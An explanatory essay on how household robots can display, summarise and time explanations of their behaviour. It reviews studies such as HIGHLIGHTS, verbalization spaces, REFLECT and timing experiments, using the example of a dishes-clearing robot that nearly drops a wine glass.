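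In an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, the Bath group called the video experiment encouraging because people had credited a plainly mechanical robot with thinking. The science-centre result weakens that argument, but work on other robots gives it some support. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study with the humanoid robot Pepper, which found signs that people attribute more agency to a robot that displays its goals. In the laboratory study in *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, people debated a moral dilemma with a robot. Additional information on a screen made the robot seem more competent but did not change how warm it seemed or how much of a mind people thought it had.

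None of the participants relied on the robot for company. The visitors who met R5 spent a few minutes with a box on tracks with exposed wires, and novelty alone could explain much of their interest. Wortham and Theodorou hoped to run trials in places such as retirement homes, where a robot could become part of somebody's day. Such trials would be a much better test, especially if they lasted for months.

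### Would it work for a learned policy?

R5 is unusually easy to display. It has only six drives, and a person named each of them. The planner that selects the behaviour also reports it, so when "Roam" lights up, the planner has called Roam.

A learned policy has no such names, so a display would need another source of labels. Some slow layers already produce short verbal subtasks. For other policies, researchers can match patterns in the model's internal activity to concepts such as "bowl grasped", as the failure detector MIND does. Either kind of label could flash, glow and dim as R5's drives do. But "bowl grasped" would be a second program's interpretation of the policy's activity, and the label would look the same to a viewer whether that interpretation was right or wrong.

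A household robot that accepts any verbal instruction might also show new labels with every chore, and its owner would have to read them. Someone who watches R5 every day, by contrast, can learn where six drives are on the screen and notice at a glance when an unusual one lights up.

*Unveiling the Learning Curve* studies robots that are still learning from rewards. It compares a robot that voices its "inner speech" in reaction to rewards with one that expresses emotions and one that does both. These reactions could help an owner follow how the learning is going, but an expression of pleasure doesn't show which part of the robot's policy moved its arm.

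All the accuracy scores above come from the Bath group's own experiments with hand-written plans. People who could see six correct labels averaged no more than 59% of the marks. They would probably do worse with labels that change from chore to chore and are sometimes wrong.

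## How can thousands of decisions be reduced to a few statements?

A live display is no use to an owner who has left the room. If the dishes robot takes four minutes to clear the table, its slow layer makes 1,920 choices and its fast layer sends 48,000 motion commands. The returning owner wants a summary of two or three sentences. Every method of summarizing follows a rule about what to leave out, and any such rule can omit something the owner needed to know.

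One small incident is enough to compare the methods. At 19:42, the robot is carrying a wine glass to the rack when the glass slips a few millimetres. The fast layer sends 60 commands over 0.3 seconds to tighten the grip from 5 to 9 newtons. The slow layer changes the step from "carry the glass to the rack" to "set the glass down on the counter", and keeps that step for two seconds, or 16 choices. The robot then picks the glass up again and loads it unbroken.

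A robot that nearly drops a glass may drop one later, so its owner has good reason to want to know about the slip. Many summaries would omit it because nothing broke.

### Averaging over a time window

The software can divide the chore into equal windows of time and report one average for each. If the robot holds the glass throughout a window of T seconds that includes the slip, the average grip in newtons is

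5 + (4 × 0.3) / T

The average grip force is 6.2 newtons over a one-second window, 5.12 over ten seconds and 5.02 over a minute. If the robot's normal grip varies by half a newton from one glass to the next, nobody could spot the slip in averages over windows longer than about 2.4 seconds.

The software can't average steps, but it can report the most common step in each window. In a one-minute window, only 16 of the 480 choices are to set the glass down, so the software would report another step, such as carrying. One-second windows would show the change of step but produce 240 statements for a four-minute chore.

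Reporting each window's highest value instead of its average would preserve the 9 newtons however long the window is. But a single faulty sensor reading would then look the same as a slip. Averages are better for quantities that change slowly, such as battery level. The glow of ABOD3's labels is also a kind of average.

### Reporting only changes that last

A summary can also report only changes, much as the muttering robot named behaviours when its planner selected them. To leave out brief changes, the software can wait until a change has lasted for a minimum time, such as one second, before reporting it.

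The robot then leaves out the 0.3-second change of grip but still reports the change of step. One second after starting to lower the glass, it says, "I'm setting the glass down on the counter." This tells the owner what the robot did but not why. If the minimum were three seconds, the robot would report nothing.

This rule treats brief events as unimportant, which is wrong for slips and collisions. It also fails when a robot keeps switching between options. If the arm alternates between two bowls every half second for a minute, no choice lasts long enough to report, although the owner can see that something is wrong.

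Software can instead record any change that is large enough, however brief. Zhu, Perera and colleagues describe such a log for ARMAR-III, a kitchen robot in Karlsruhe, in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. The software adds an entry when the plan reaches a new step or the robot's base gets a new target. It also adds one when the fingers close or open by more than a set amount, and labels the entry a grasp if they closed and a release if they opened.

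With these rules, the log might not record any finger movement when the glass slipped, because the fingers barely moved. If they moved enough, the log would show a second grasp of a glass already in the hand. The log has no category for a slip, so any mention of one in a summary based on it would be a guess.

### Moving up the plan

Zhu and colleagues' log has three levels. A task is a whole activity, such as preparing a salad. An action is one step of the plan, such as grasping or pouring. A primitive action is a single movement of the base or hand, or the moment of a grasp or release. Moving up a level shortens the account, as long as the robot's plan has named levels.

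At the top level, the dishes robot would report "I cleared the table." At the action level, it would report that it picked up the glass, set it down on the counter, picked it up again and put it in the rack. An attentive owner might ask why it set the glass down first. The tightened grip belongs at the lowest level, among hundreds of small movements that the owner is unlikely to read about.

A report that describes every action is also still too long for a user to listen to on most evenings. Figure's robot performed 61 actions in four minutes, so reading out a sentence for each would take about as long as the chore.

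An explanation can leave out lower levels and still give more than one reason. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested this with underwater vehicles, which operators can't watch directly. An expert talked through videos of missions, and the researchers turned the commentary into a tree of possible reasons for each behaviour. For example, a vehicle might spiral upwards to get a satellite position fix or to reach a safe depth. The leaves added details, for instance, that the fix would improve the survey data.

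Twenty-one experts who worked with such vehicles were split into three groups of seven, and each group watched videos with a different kind of explanation. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had improved their understanding. Several brief reasons from the top of the tree scored 5.86, several detailed reasons 5.31, and one detailed reason 5.00. The advantage of the brief reasons was statistically significant, but nobody tested whether the experts had actually understood the vehicle.

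The result still suggests a sensible way to shorten a report. If the dishes robot can't tell a slip from a faulty finger sensor, reporting "the glass slipped or my finger sensor is faulty" is more useful than describing only one possibility in detail.

### Selecting the most important moments

Going up the plan shortens every part of the chore equally. A highlights reel instead leaves most of it out and shows a few moments in full. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a way to select these moments automatically for software that has a Q-value, or expected reward, for each action. The importance of a situation s is

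I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all available actions a

The gap is large when a wrong action would lead to a much worse result. A driver about to pass the right motorway exit is in an important situation, while one choosing between two equally fast streets is not.

The program plays many simulated runs and keeps a fixed number of clips. When a new situation is more important than the least important one kept, its clip replaces that situation's clip. Each clip also includes what happened just before and after the situation. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 game states each, taken from 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man. At the rate of the dishes robot's slow layer, 40 states would last five seconds.

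Forty people watched clips of three software players that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. They compared two players at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best player, perhaps because it took more risks early on.

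Important moments can be very similar to one another, so Amir and Amir also tried a version that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the collection. In a second experiment, with 48 people, this version raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 when the two players were closest in skill, but made no significant difference in the two easier comparisons.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned. In one comparison, they chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it has left out.

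The experiments tested whether people could judge a player's skill, not whether they could find out what had happened in a particular game. For the slipping glass, the formula has a further weakness. Suppose the robot rates its possible actions on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Carrying the glass normally | When the glass slips |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Keep moving: 95 | Tighten the grip: 90 |
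| Second-best action | Pause: 94 | Keep the same grip: 40 |
| Worst action | Open the hand: 0 | Open the hand: 0 |
| Best minus worst | 95 | 90 |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 50 |

Opening the hand would be disastrous at any point while the robot holds a glass, so the formula gives ordinary carrying a slightly higher importance score than the slip. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this kind of problem arises when software has many possible actions and would never consider the worst. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which clearly picks out the slip in the example.

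Both versions rely on the robot's own estimates. If the policy wrongly gave "keep the same grip" a score of 88 during the slip, the gap would be only 2 and the summary would omit the clip. Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained player may not recognise the situations that people consider important. They suggest combining the estimates of several players.

Many learned policies have no Q-values. For these, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which calls the best-to-worst gap "riskiness", uses a measure based on the difference in probability between the policy's two most likely actions. This is easy to compute, but it measures how strongly the policy favors one action, not how much the choice matters. For example, a policy can favor one action just as strongly when the robot is turning its wrist in mid-air as when it is catching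 a glass.

### Replaying the recording slowly

A slow replay keeps everything in the recording. At one-tenth speed, the 0.3-second correction to the grip lasts three seconds, which is long enough to see. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures only nine pictures of the correction, and slowing the replay doesn't add more. The pictures may show the glass moving but won't show the force of the grip, so the display also needs a graph of the sensor readings.

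At one-tenth speed, the owner needs 40 minutes to watch the four-minute chore, and the motion commands still go by at 20 a second. Amir and Amir argue that people who review long recordings may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss the important parts. People made poor choices after watching only the start of play, which supports this argument.

Replay therefore works best when another method has found the right moment. The owner could tap "I set the glass down on the counter" and see the five seconds around it. But under the earlier privacy compromise, the robot would delete images after 30 seconds unless something went wrong, so it might already have deleted the images of the slip.

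### Describing the robot's habits in advance

A policy summary describes how a robot generally behaves, so the owner can read or watch it before the robot starts. HIGHLIGHTS produces these summaries as video clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) moves towards summaries in words, and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study.

For the dishes robot, the maker could simulate 100 slips, group the robot's responses and report the most common: "If a glass slips, I usually grip it harder and set it down." This could help an owner who is about to go out and wants to know what the robot would do if a glass slipped. But "usually" might mean 94 times out of 100, and the other six could all involve wet crystal, so the summary should include the exceptions, or at least their number. Because the summary is based on simulated slips, it also can't show whether a glass slipped this evening.

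A summary that compares two policies can be shorter still, because it can leave out everything they have in common. *I Don't Think So* (2021) summarises the situations in which two programs choose different actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) searches for scenarios in which two robots choose different actions and end up in different states. The search needs both conditions because opposite movements can cancel out, leaving the robots in the same state despite their different actions.

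Makers could use this kind of comparison after a software update. An owner who already knows the robot may need to hear only that it now sets a slipping glass down instead of continuing to the rack. The comparison would leave out any fault that both versions share.

### Letting the user ask for more

The methods described so far fix the amount of detail in advance. A group led by Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University let people adjust the detail after hearing a first account. The group's CoBots are wheeled robots that carry items and guide visitors around office buildings, usually out of sight of the people who sent them.

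Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization*, define a "verbalization space" with three dimensions:

- Abstraction is the vocabulary. Its four levels run from map coordinates, through distances and angles, then left and right turns, to landmarks such as the kitchen.
- Locality is the part of the trip that the account covers: the whole route, a region such as one floor, or the surroundings of one place.
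- Specificity is the number of details. A general picture covers the route as a whole, a summary covers each floor, and a detailed narrative covers every stretch between turns.

This gives 36 (4 × 3 × 3) ways to describe the same trip. The software picks the vocabulary, labels the route with it, keeps the part the user wants and divides that part into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment. One short account is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

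On 24 test routes, detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, while general pictures averaged 10 to 18. At 150 words a minute, a 104-word narrative would take 42 seconds to say, and a 10-word general picture would take four seconds.

When a user asks for a different account, the robot switches to another point in this space. According to *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016), a developer might want a long account with battery levels, while a visitor might want only the travel time between two offices. If someone hears about the whole route and then asks only about the elevator, the locality changes, but the vocabulary and the number of details stay the same.

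To interpret such requests, Veloso's group collected 2,400 of them from 100 people online and trained a classifier to decide which of the three dimensions a request referred to and in which direction. It chose the right one of the six possible labels 73% of the time. Veloso's *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (2017) describes a test with seven people and 84 new requests, in which the classifier was right only 55% of the time. The participants said the new account matched what they expected in 40 of the 84 cases and almost matched in another 12. A language model would probably interpret such requests better today.

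For the dishes robot, locality could range from the whole table to one glass, and abstraction from newtons to "the wine glass". An owner who hears "I cleared the table" could ask for more about the glasses and learn that the robot set one down on the way. If the owner then asked what the robot had measured, it could report that its grip rose to 9 newtons at 19:42. The owner could therefore find out about the slip by asking two questions, but "I cleared the table" gives them no reason to ask either one.

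### Summaries written from a log

A language model can write a summary without a template for every kind of event. The software still has to turn camera images, sounds and joint readings into text and decide which to give the model. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) did this with three levels of summary.

The lowest level lists the objects in every camera frame with their states and positions, such as an apple inside a bowl, along with any sounds. The middle level keeps a frame only if this description has changed, a sound has started or stopped, or the robot has finished a subgoal. The top level keeps only the frames at the end of each subgoal.

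The language model, GPT-4, first checks whether each subgoal succeeded. If one failed, the model receives the middle level up to that point and explains what happened. In one example, it explained that a robot had failed to put a pot on the stove because it had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan.

Liu and colleagues tested several versions on simulated failures. The table gives the results for failures in carrying out the plan.

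| What the language model did | Correct explanation | Correct time of failure | Successful repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked subgoals, then read the relevant events | 88.4% | 96.0% | 79.1% |
| Read only the ends of subgoals | 76.7% | 74.4% | 51.2% |
| Summarised all the sensor text itself | 55.8% | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| Explained the failure without checking subgoals first | 46.5% | 62.8% | 60.5% |

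Leaving out the events between subgoals reduced accuracy, and so did letting the model decide which sensor data mattered, though newer models might choose better. In the simulation, the software had perfect information about every object. On a real robot arm, recognition errors lowered the scores slightly. Removing the sound recordings lowered the accuracy of both explanations and times by about 20% for this type of failure.

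All the recordings in the main dataset ended in failure, but the glass that slipped ended up safely in the rack. Every subgoal succeeded, so the model would have no failed step to analyze. The middle level would record that the glass stood on the counter for a moment, but not that it slipped, because it never left the hand. The microphone might pick up a clink if the glass hit a finger.

*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, which uses a language model to narrate a robot's work in three modes. Alert mode covers only what needs the user's attention. Info mode summarises what the robot sensed and planned, without numbers or the names of parts. Debug mode includes everything. According to the paper, RONAR did better than earlier methods and made recovery from failures more efficient. The paper also lists differing sample rates and the volume of data as obstacles to narration.

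In debug mode, the owner could read about the 9 newtons. In info mode, the owner might read that the robot adjusted its grip and set the glass down. In alert mode, the owner would read about the slip only if the software classed it as needing attention. RONAR also avoids narrating behaviour it has already described. This is helpful when a robot loads 20 dishes, but the software would need to treat a second slip as a new event.

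Over months, even a selective log becomes too long to read. If the dishes robot wrote 30 words for each of 61 actions every evening, it would produce about 670,000 words a year, or 46 hours of reading. The software therefore has to find the entries relevant to a question before it writes an answer. Zhu and colleagues built an early version for the robot ARMAR-III. Their software filters the log according to the user's question, adds the names of nearby furniture and objects, and fills in templates.

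Retrieval can also miss the slip. If the owner asks "Did you nearly drop anything?", a search for similar words may not find an entry that reads "grip force 9 N, 0.3 s". Somebody has to label such entries in advance, or write software that detects a near miss from the numbers. A language model may also write a fluent but false account of the entries the search finds.

### Who decides what to leave out?

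The maker will usually choose the rule for what the summary includes, and has some interest in a summary that sounds uneventful. For example, a finger pad might wear down over a month, so that six glasses slip each evening instead of one, though the robot catches them all. If the summary covers only failures, it will read "I cleared the table and nothing broke" every night until the robot drops a glass.

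The bias can be accidental. An engineer might set a one-second minimum to stop the robot chattering, without thinking about slips. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts use, which often show only an athlete's successes. They wanted theirs to include important moments whether or not the player did well.

Letting the owner choose the level of detail solves only part of the problem, because an owner can ask for shorter reports but can't be expected to know that slips last 0.3 seconds. The robot could also choose. Sakai and Nagai argue that the right level depends on what the user knows and on the trust between user and robot. But if a robot gave less detail to people who trusted it more, it would say the least about its faults to the owners least likely to check on it.

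Reporting a count of near misses would be a simple safeguard. "I cleared the table. Six glasses slipped, and I caught them all" takes about five seconds to say, and an owner who heard "one glass" last month can tell that something has changed. Makers could also publish their selection rules, and outside testers could check them by staging 50 slips and counting how many appear in the robot's reports. This would directly measure how many near misses the robot omits, which none of the studies above did.

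Whoever sets the rule has to weigh what it keeps against the delay it causes and the attention it requires. The table compares the methods, using the slipping glass as an example to judge the risk that each one leaves something out.

| Method | Detail kept | Delay added | Attention demanded | Risk of omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over a window | General level of each reading | Up to one window | Low with long windows | High: the slip vanishes in windows over about 2.4 seconds |
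| Changes that last | Steps longer than the minimum | The minimum, such as one second | Low to moderate | High for brief events: reports the set-down, not the slip |
| Higher plan level | Named tasks or actions | None for the current step | Low for tasks, high for actions | High: shows the detour at the action level, but not its cause |
| Important moments | A few clips in full | Until the run ends | About 25 seconds for five clips | Depends on the formula and the robot's own estimates |
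| Slow replay | Everything recorded | Ten times the length of the event at one-tenth speed | Very high without a marked moment | Low in the recording, high if the owner stops watching |
| Habits in advance | Typical responses | None during the chore | Moderate, before the chore | Certain for this evening's slip |
| Verbalization space | Whatever the user asks for | One exchange per request | Low at first, then up to the user | High unless the user knows to ask |
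| Language model and log | Events that the software selected | Until the run ends, plus writing time | Low | High for near misses, unless the log labels them |

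## When should an explanation come, and how long should it be?

A count of near misses can wait until the chore is over, because nothing needs rescuing by then. Other information loses its value within seconds. Suppose the dishes robot is about to load the wooden salad bowl that will crack in the wash. Its failure detector can't catch this mistake, so only the owner can save the bowl, and their options depend on when the robot mentions it:

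| When the robot mentions the bowl | What the owner can still do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before picking it up | Forbid it or take the bowl away | The robot has to know its next step and may have to wait |
| While carrying it | Stop the arm | The owner has only a few seconds |
| After loading it | Take the bowl out, if the wash hasn't started | The owner has to undo the robot's work |
| Only when asked | Whatever is still possible by then | The owner has to suspect something first |

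Most experiments on timing have measured people's ratings of a robot, such as how much they trust it. Fewer have tested whether people understood the robot, and fewer still whether they did a job better. Ratings can improve even when neither understanding nor performance does.

### Before or after the action

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulator to compare explanations given before and after an action. Each of 32 people experienced four versions of a self-driving car. One gave no explanations, one explained its actions beforehand, one explained them afterwards, and one explained them beforehand and let the driver approve or reject them. The situations included a swerving vehicle and an approaching police car, according to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*

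People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained itself before acting, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. The car didn't need their help, so the experiment can't show whether an early explanation would help a driver prevent an accident. The explanations also didn't make the car drive better, so the extra trust was not necessarily better calibrated.

Earlier driving studies that Du and colleagues summarise fit this pattern. Koo and colleagues (2016) and Forster and colleagues (2017) found that explanations given before the car acted improved people's opinion of it. In a study by Körber and colleagues (2018), the car first asked the driver to take over and then explained why. Drivers felt they understood the car better but did not trust it significantly more.

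In a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues, drivers felt best about the car when it gave only the reason for its action. They drove most safely when it also described how it was acting, and least safely when it gave only that description. A maker who relied on the drivers' feelings would therefore not have chosen the safest message.

To explain an action in advance, the car must also predict the situation. Laurel Thomas, writing for the university, reports that Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, thinks such explanations will depend on better information about roads and traffic.

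LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, studied failures rather than normal operation. They showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy (a tray). The experimenter sabotaged the task in one of three ways. With one version of its software, the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. With another, it named the action that had failed after trying it. With the third, it checked its assumptions as it worked, such as whether the caddy was within reach, and reported a violated assumption before attempting the action.

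Afterwards, people chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| What went wrong | Bare report of failure | Explained afterwards | Explained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People also trusted the robot most when it explained the problem in advance (4.47 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for late explanations and 3.66 for the bare report), and 127 of the 186 preferred this version.

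However, the advance explanations also contained better information. When the bin was empty, the late explanation was that the robot couldn't pick up a screw because it hadn't been able to detect one. This was true, but 52% of the people who heard it concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot couldn't see them. Only 5% made that mistake after the bare report. The mistake might lead someone to adjust the robot's camera instead of refilling the bin. A late explanation that named the empty bin might have done as well as the early one, but LeMasurier and colleagues didn't test this.

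Even people's ratings of the timing depended partly on the content. The bare report and the late explanation came at the same point, but people rated the late explanation's timing as more appropriate (4.35 out of 7, compared with 3.76).

The researchers added the assumption checks to the robot's plan by hand, so the robot could give advance notice only of problems that somebody had foreseen. The dishes robot would mention the salad bowl only if its maker had thought to add a check for wood. Early notice isn't always best, either, as some participants thought it reasonable for the robot to take some time to solve the problem on its own before reporting it.

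### One step at a time

A robot can also give a long explanation in parts, each just before the step it concerns. Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, tested this with 60 engineering students, who steered a robot remotely around obstacles in a simulated clinic and then treated patients. At each obstacle the robot stopped and gave directions in one of three ways:

- one sentence listing all four turns before the student started
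- four short instructions, each given once the student had carried out the last
- eight more detailed instructions, also given one by one

Half of the students had 70 seconds to get past each obstacle, and the other half had no time limit. In both groups, students did worse with the single sentence than with either set of step-by-step instructions. They took longer, hit obstacles more often, made more wrong movements and asked the experimenter for more help. They also trusted the robot less.

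The eight detailed instructions led to fewer collisions, wrong movements and requests for help than the four short ones, but only in the group without a time limit. Under time pressure, the two versions did not differ significantly on any measure. Kumar and colleagues conclude that brief instructions are enough in an emergency. That is plausible, but they analysed the two groups separately and didn't test whether the benefit of detail depended on the time limit. Of the students under time pressure, 43% liked the detailed instructions best because these saved them from having to think, and 40% liked the short ones best.

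The robot in this experiment gave people instructions rather than explaining its own decisions. Students who forgot the third turn drove into something, but an owner who forgets why the dishes robot set a bowl down can just keep watching.

*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to split a robot's explanation of its plan into parts that the robot gives as it carries out the plan. The method builds on model reconciliation, in which an explanation is a set of corrections to the person's mental model. Software works out which plan the person expects and finds the first step where the robot's plan differs. Just before that step, the robot gives the corrections needed to make the two plans agree up to that point. The software then works out the person's new expected plan and repeats the process until nothing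 more needs explaining.

The owner who expected the dishes robot to put the blue bowl straight into the rack did not know two facts about grips and one about wine glasses. Suppose the robot loads the bowl and then a wine glass. It first departs from the plan the owner expected when it sets the bowl down on the counter, so it explains the two facts about grips just before it sets the bowl down. It explains that wine glasses go only in the upper rack when it is about to load the glass.

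If the robot splits an explanation into parts, a later correction may make an earlier step look wrong. For example, if the robot mentions at the tenth dish that the counter is dirty, the owner may wonder why it already put the bowl there. Zakershahrak and colleagues therefore look for corrections that keep the earlier steps looking sensible. A full search takes too long, so in practice they use a quicker one that backtracks if it finds a conflict. This means the software has to prepare all the parts of the explanation before the robot starts, even though the robot delivers them later.

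They also built two variants. One explains only the next action, on the assumption that busy people don't look back at earlier ones. The other allows for a person who considers several plans equally good. The owner thought a wine glass could go in either rack, so loading it in the upper one wouldn't seem odd, and this variant would leave out the third fact.

To test the method, the researchers recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover. They withheld some facts about the rover, such as its limited storage space. For each of 30 actions, people judged whether the rover was doing something questionable, and they also had to solve three spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random and actually wrong.

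| How people received the explanation | Correct judgements | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In parts, at random times | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In parts, matching the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| In parts, matching only the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| In parts, matching any equally good plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

People also reported a lower mental workload with the three timed versions than with the other two (p = 0.0068), although the researchers expected the interruptions to make the task feel more hurried. The parts of the random version contained one fact each on average, as few as in any timed version, yet people did worse with it than when they heard everything at once. So the timed versions helped because people heard each fact when they needed it, not just because they heard less at a time.

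The researchers excluded 56 people who failed to flag both random actions. This removed careless participants, but also anyone the explanations had made too trusting. So although the experiment shows that well-timed explanations prevent unnecessary doubts, it can't show whether they make people overlook real mistakes.

### Explanations nobody asked for

Many of these explanations came without a request. Zhu (2020), in *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust*, measured whether unrequested explanations change how closely people watch a robot. Participants managed supplies on a computer while a small robot behind them turned towards whichever coloured block it was collecting. The robot worked silently, announced its next action ("I am going to collect red resources"), or announced the action and added that the participant was running low on that colour and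 might need a lot of it. Each participant experienced all three versions.

Among the 21 people with usable data, trust fell by 0.4 points from its starting level when the robot was silent. It rose by 0.4 when the robot announced its actions and by 0.8 when it also gave reasons. There was good evidence that both kinds of announcement led to more trust than silence, but only weak evidence that giving reasons increased trust further. Several participants found the reasons wordy and unnecessary.

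However, the trust questionnaire favoured a robot that talks. Three of its 14 questions were about how often the robot would provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people. A rise of about 54 percentage points on each of those three alone would account for the whole difference in scores between the silent robot and the one that gave reasons.

Zhu also had video of 17 people, showing how often they turned round to look at the robot. They spent 4.2% of their time watching the silent robot, 3.3% watching the one that announced its actions and 2.5% watching the one that gave reasons. The overall evidence for an effect was inconclusive, though the evidence for a difference between silence and reasons was stronger. Some people said they had to turn round to find out what the silent robot was doing, so an announcement saved them effort. But an owner who stops looking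 because the robot keeps talking won't see its mistakes, such as picking up the wrong bowl.

Giving reasons doesn't necessarily make a robot seem more capable. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people short videos of two simulated robots playing a complicated form of noughts and crosses. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves, for example by saying it had blocked its opponent, while the other only announced them. In the third group, both robots only announced their moves. After each video, people bet on the winner.

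People found the explaining robot more human-like and lively, perhaps because it talked more, but they did not rate it as more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. They placed 90 of the 183 bets (49%) on it.

Explanations made less difference than Ambsdorf and colleagues had expected. Both robots ran the same game-playing software, so neither was more likely to win. If participants had judged the robot more competent because it explained its moves, they would have been trusting it too much. The colour of the robots may have mattered more. When neither robot explained its moves, people placed 57 of 93 bets on the red one.

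### Waiting to be asked

A robot can save its user time by explaining itself only on request. In *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, Kumar and Edan (2025) had a robot arm sort cubes and deliberately introduced problems, such as a cube out of its reach. The robot first displayed only that an error had occurred. If the user asked what the error was, the robot named the action it couldn't perform, and if the user asked why, it gave the cause.

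The researchers compared two versions of the answer to "why?". One briefly stated the cause, and the other also repeated what the robot couldn't do. Five of the ten participants fixed the problem with the brief answers and eight with the fuller ones. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, half of the participants couldn't fix the problem with the brief answers, so asking the right question doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

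This arrangement also relies on the robot to notice the error and prompt the question. A system that explains itself only when asked is therefore best for satisfying curiosity and diagnosing problems the owner already knows about.

Other studies favour a compromise. Kumar and colleagues describe a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which Chiou and colleagues compared robots that explained themselves always, on request or never. Chiou and colleagues found it best to moderate how much the robot volunteered. Han and colleagues surveyed 366 people, who preferred concise summaries and a robot that answered only a few follow-up questions.

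### How much should the robot say?

Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, varied the length and timing of captions on four videos of robots folding or moving cloth. A short caption read "Picking the cloth", and a detailed one added that the cloth was on the right side. The captions appeared either throughout the video or only when something went wrong or the robot changed its plan.

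Viewers then took the Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST), in which they put clips of each video in order, for up to six points, and answered questions about the robot's intention, for up to two more. The researchers recruited 85 people and reported keeping 58, although their group sizes add up to 59.

| Captions | People | Average score (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6.63 |
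| Short, throughout | 10 | 7.19 |
| Detailed, throughout | 14 | 5.75 |
| Short, at a change of plan | 8 | 5.95 |
| Detailed, at a change of plan | 6 | 6.73 |

Nair and colleagues suggest that robots give short explanations as they work and detailed ones when their plans change, but none of the differences in scores was statistically significant. The second-highest score came from six people and was only 0.1 points above the score with no captions. Putting clips in order is also a limited test of understanding, since someone can know that folding comes before stacking without knowing why the robot stopped.

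An explanation's content may matter more than its length. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described up to six kitchen situations to 33 people. In one scenario of this kind, an owner asks a robot to put the cups in the dishwasher, but it leaves them on the table while it goes to open the dishwasher. For each situation, participants rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5.

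The best explanation, at 4.38, gave only the facts behind the robot's decision, such as that it can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. Adding an unnecessary further action to the explanation lowered the score to 4.06. Long lists of what the robot believed (3.88) or intended (3.34) scored lower still, but much higher than explanations that gave no reason and just named the action (1.53) or the overall goal (1.59). People apparently tolerate some extra words if the explanation includes the reason.

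### Why the results conflict

Reasons made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' survey but not in Zhu's experiment, probably because participants differed in what they already knew about the robot's actions. Someone who has just read that the robot opened the dishwasher learns nothing from "I am opening the dishwasher". Participants in Zhu's experiment had their backs to the robot, so naming its next action told them something new. Similarly, the owner of the dishes robot may need only reasons when watching it, but both actions and reasons when in the next room.

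Detailed explanations helped students steer around obstacles but didn't help people who watched videos of cloth, and may have hindered them. The students needed the details to make their next movement, while the viewers could already see which side the cloth was on.

The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Ratings | Understanding | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Trust, preference, anxiety, workload | None | None |
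| LeMasurier and colleagues | Trust, intelligence, timing | Naming the cause of a failure | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | Trust, fluency, adequacy | None | Time, collisions, wrong movements, requests for help |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues | Workload | Judging the robot's actions | None |
| Zhu | Trust | None | None, but recorded time spent watching |
| Ambsdorf and colleagues | Competence, likeability and others | None | None, but recorded bets |
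| Kumar and Edan | None | None | Errors fixed |
| Nair and colleagues | Confidence, as part of the score | Ordering video clips | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Surprise, usefulness | None | None |

Only the two studies by Kumar and Edan's group measured how well people did a job, and in both the robot had already stopped and needed help. The main argument for explaining an action in advance is that somebody could then prevent a robot's mistake, but no study tested whether an announcement allowed this.

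### What 20 announcements cost

Suppose the dishes robot takes five minutes to clear 20 dishes and announces each one in a ten-word, four-second sentence. If it finishes each sentence before acting, the announcements add 80 seconds, or 27%. The table compares this policy with others at the same speaking rate.

| What the robot does | Time added | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Says ten words before every dish | 80 seconds | 27% |
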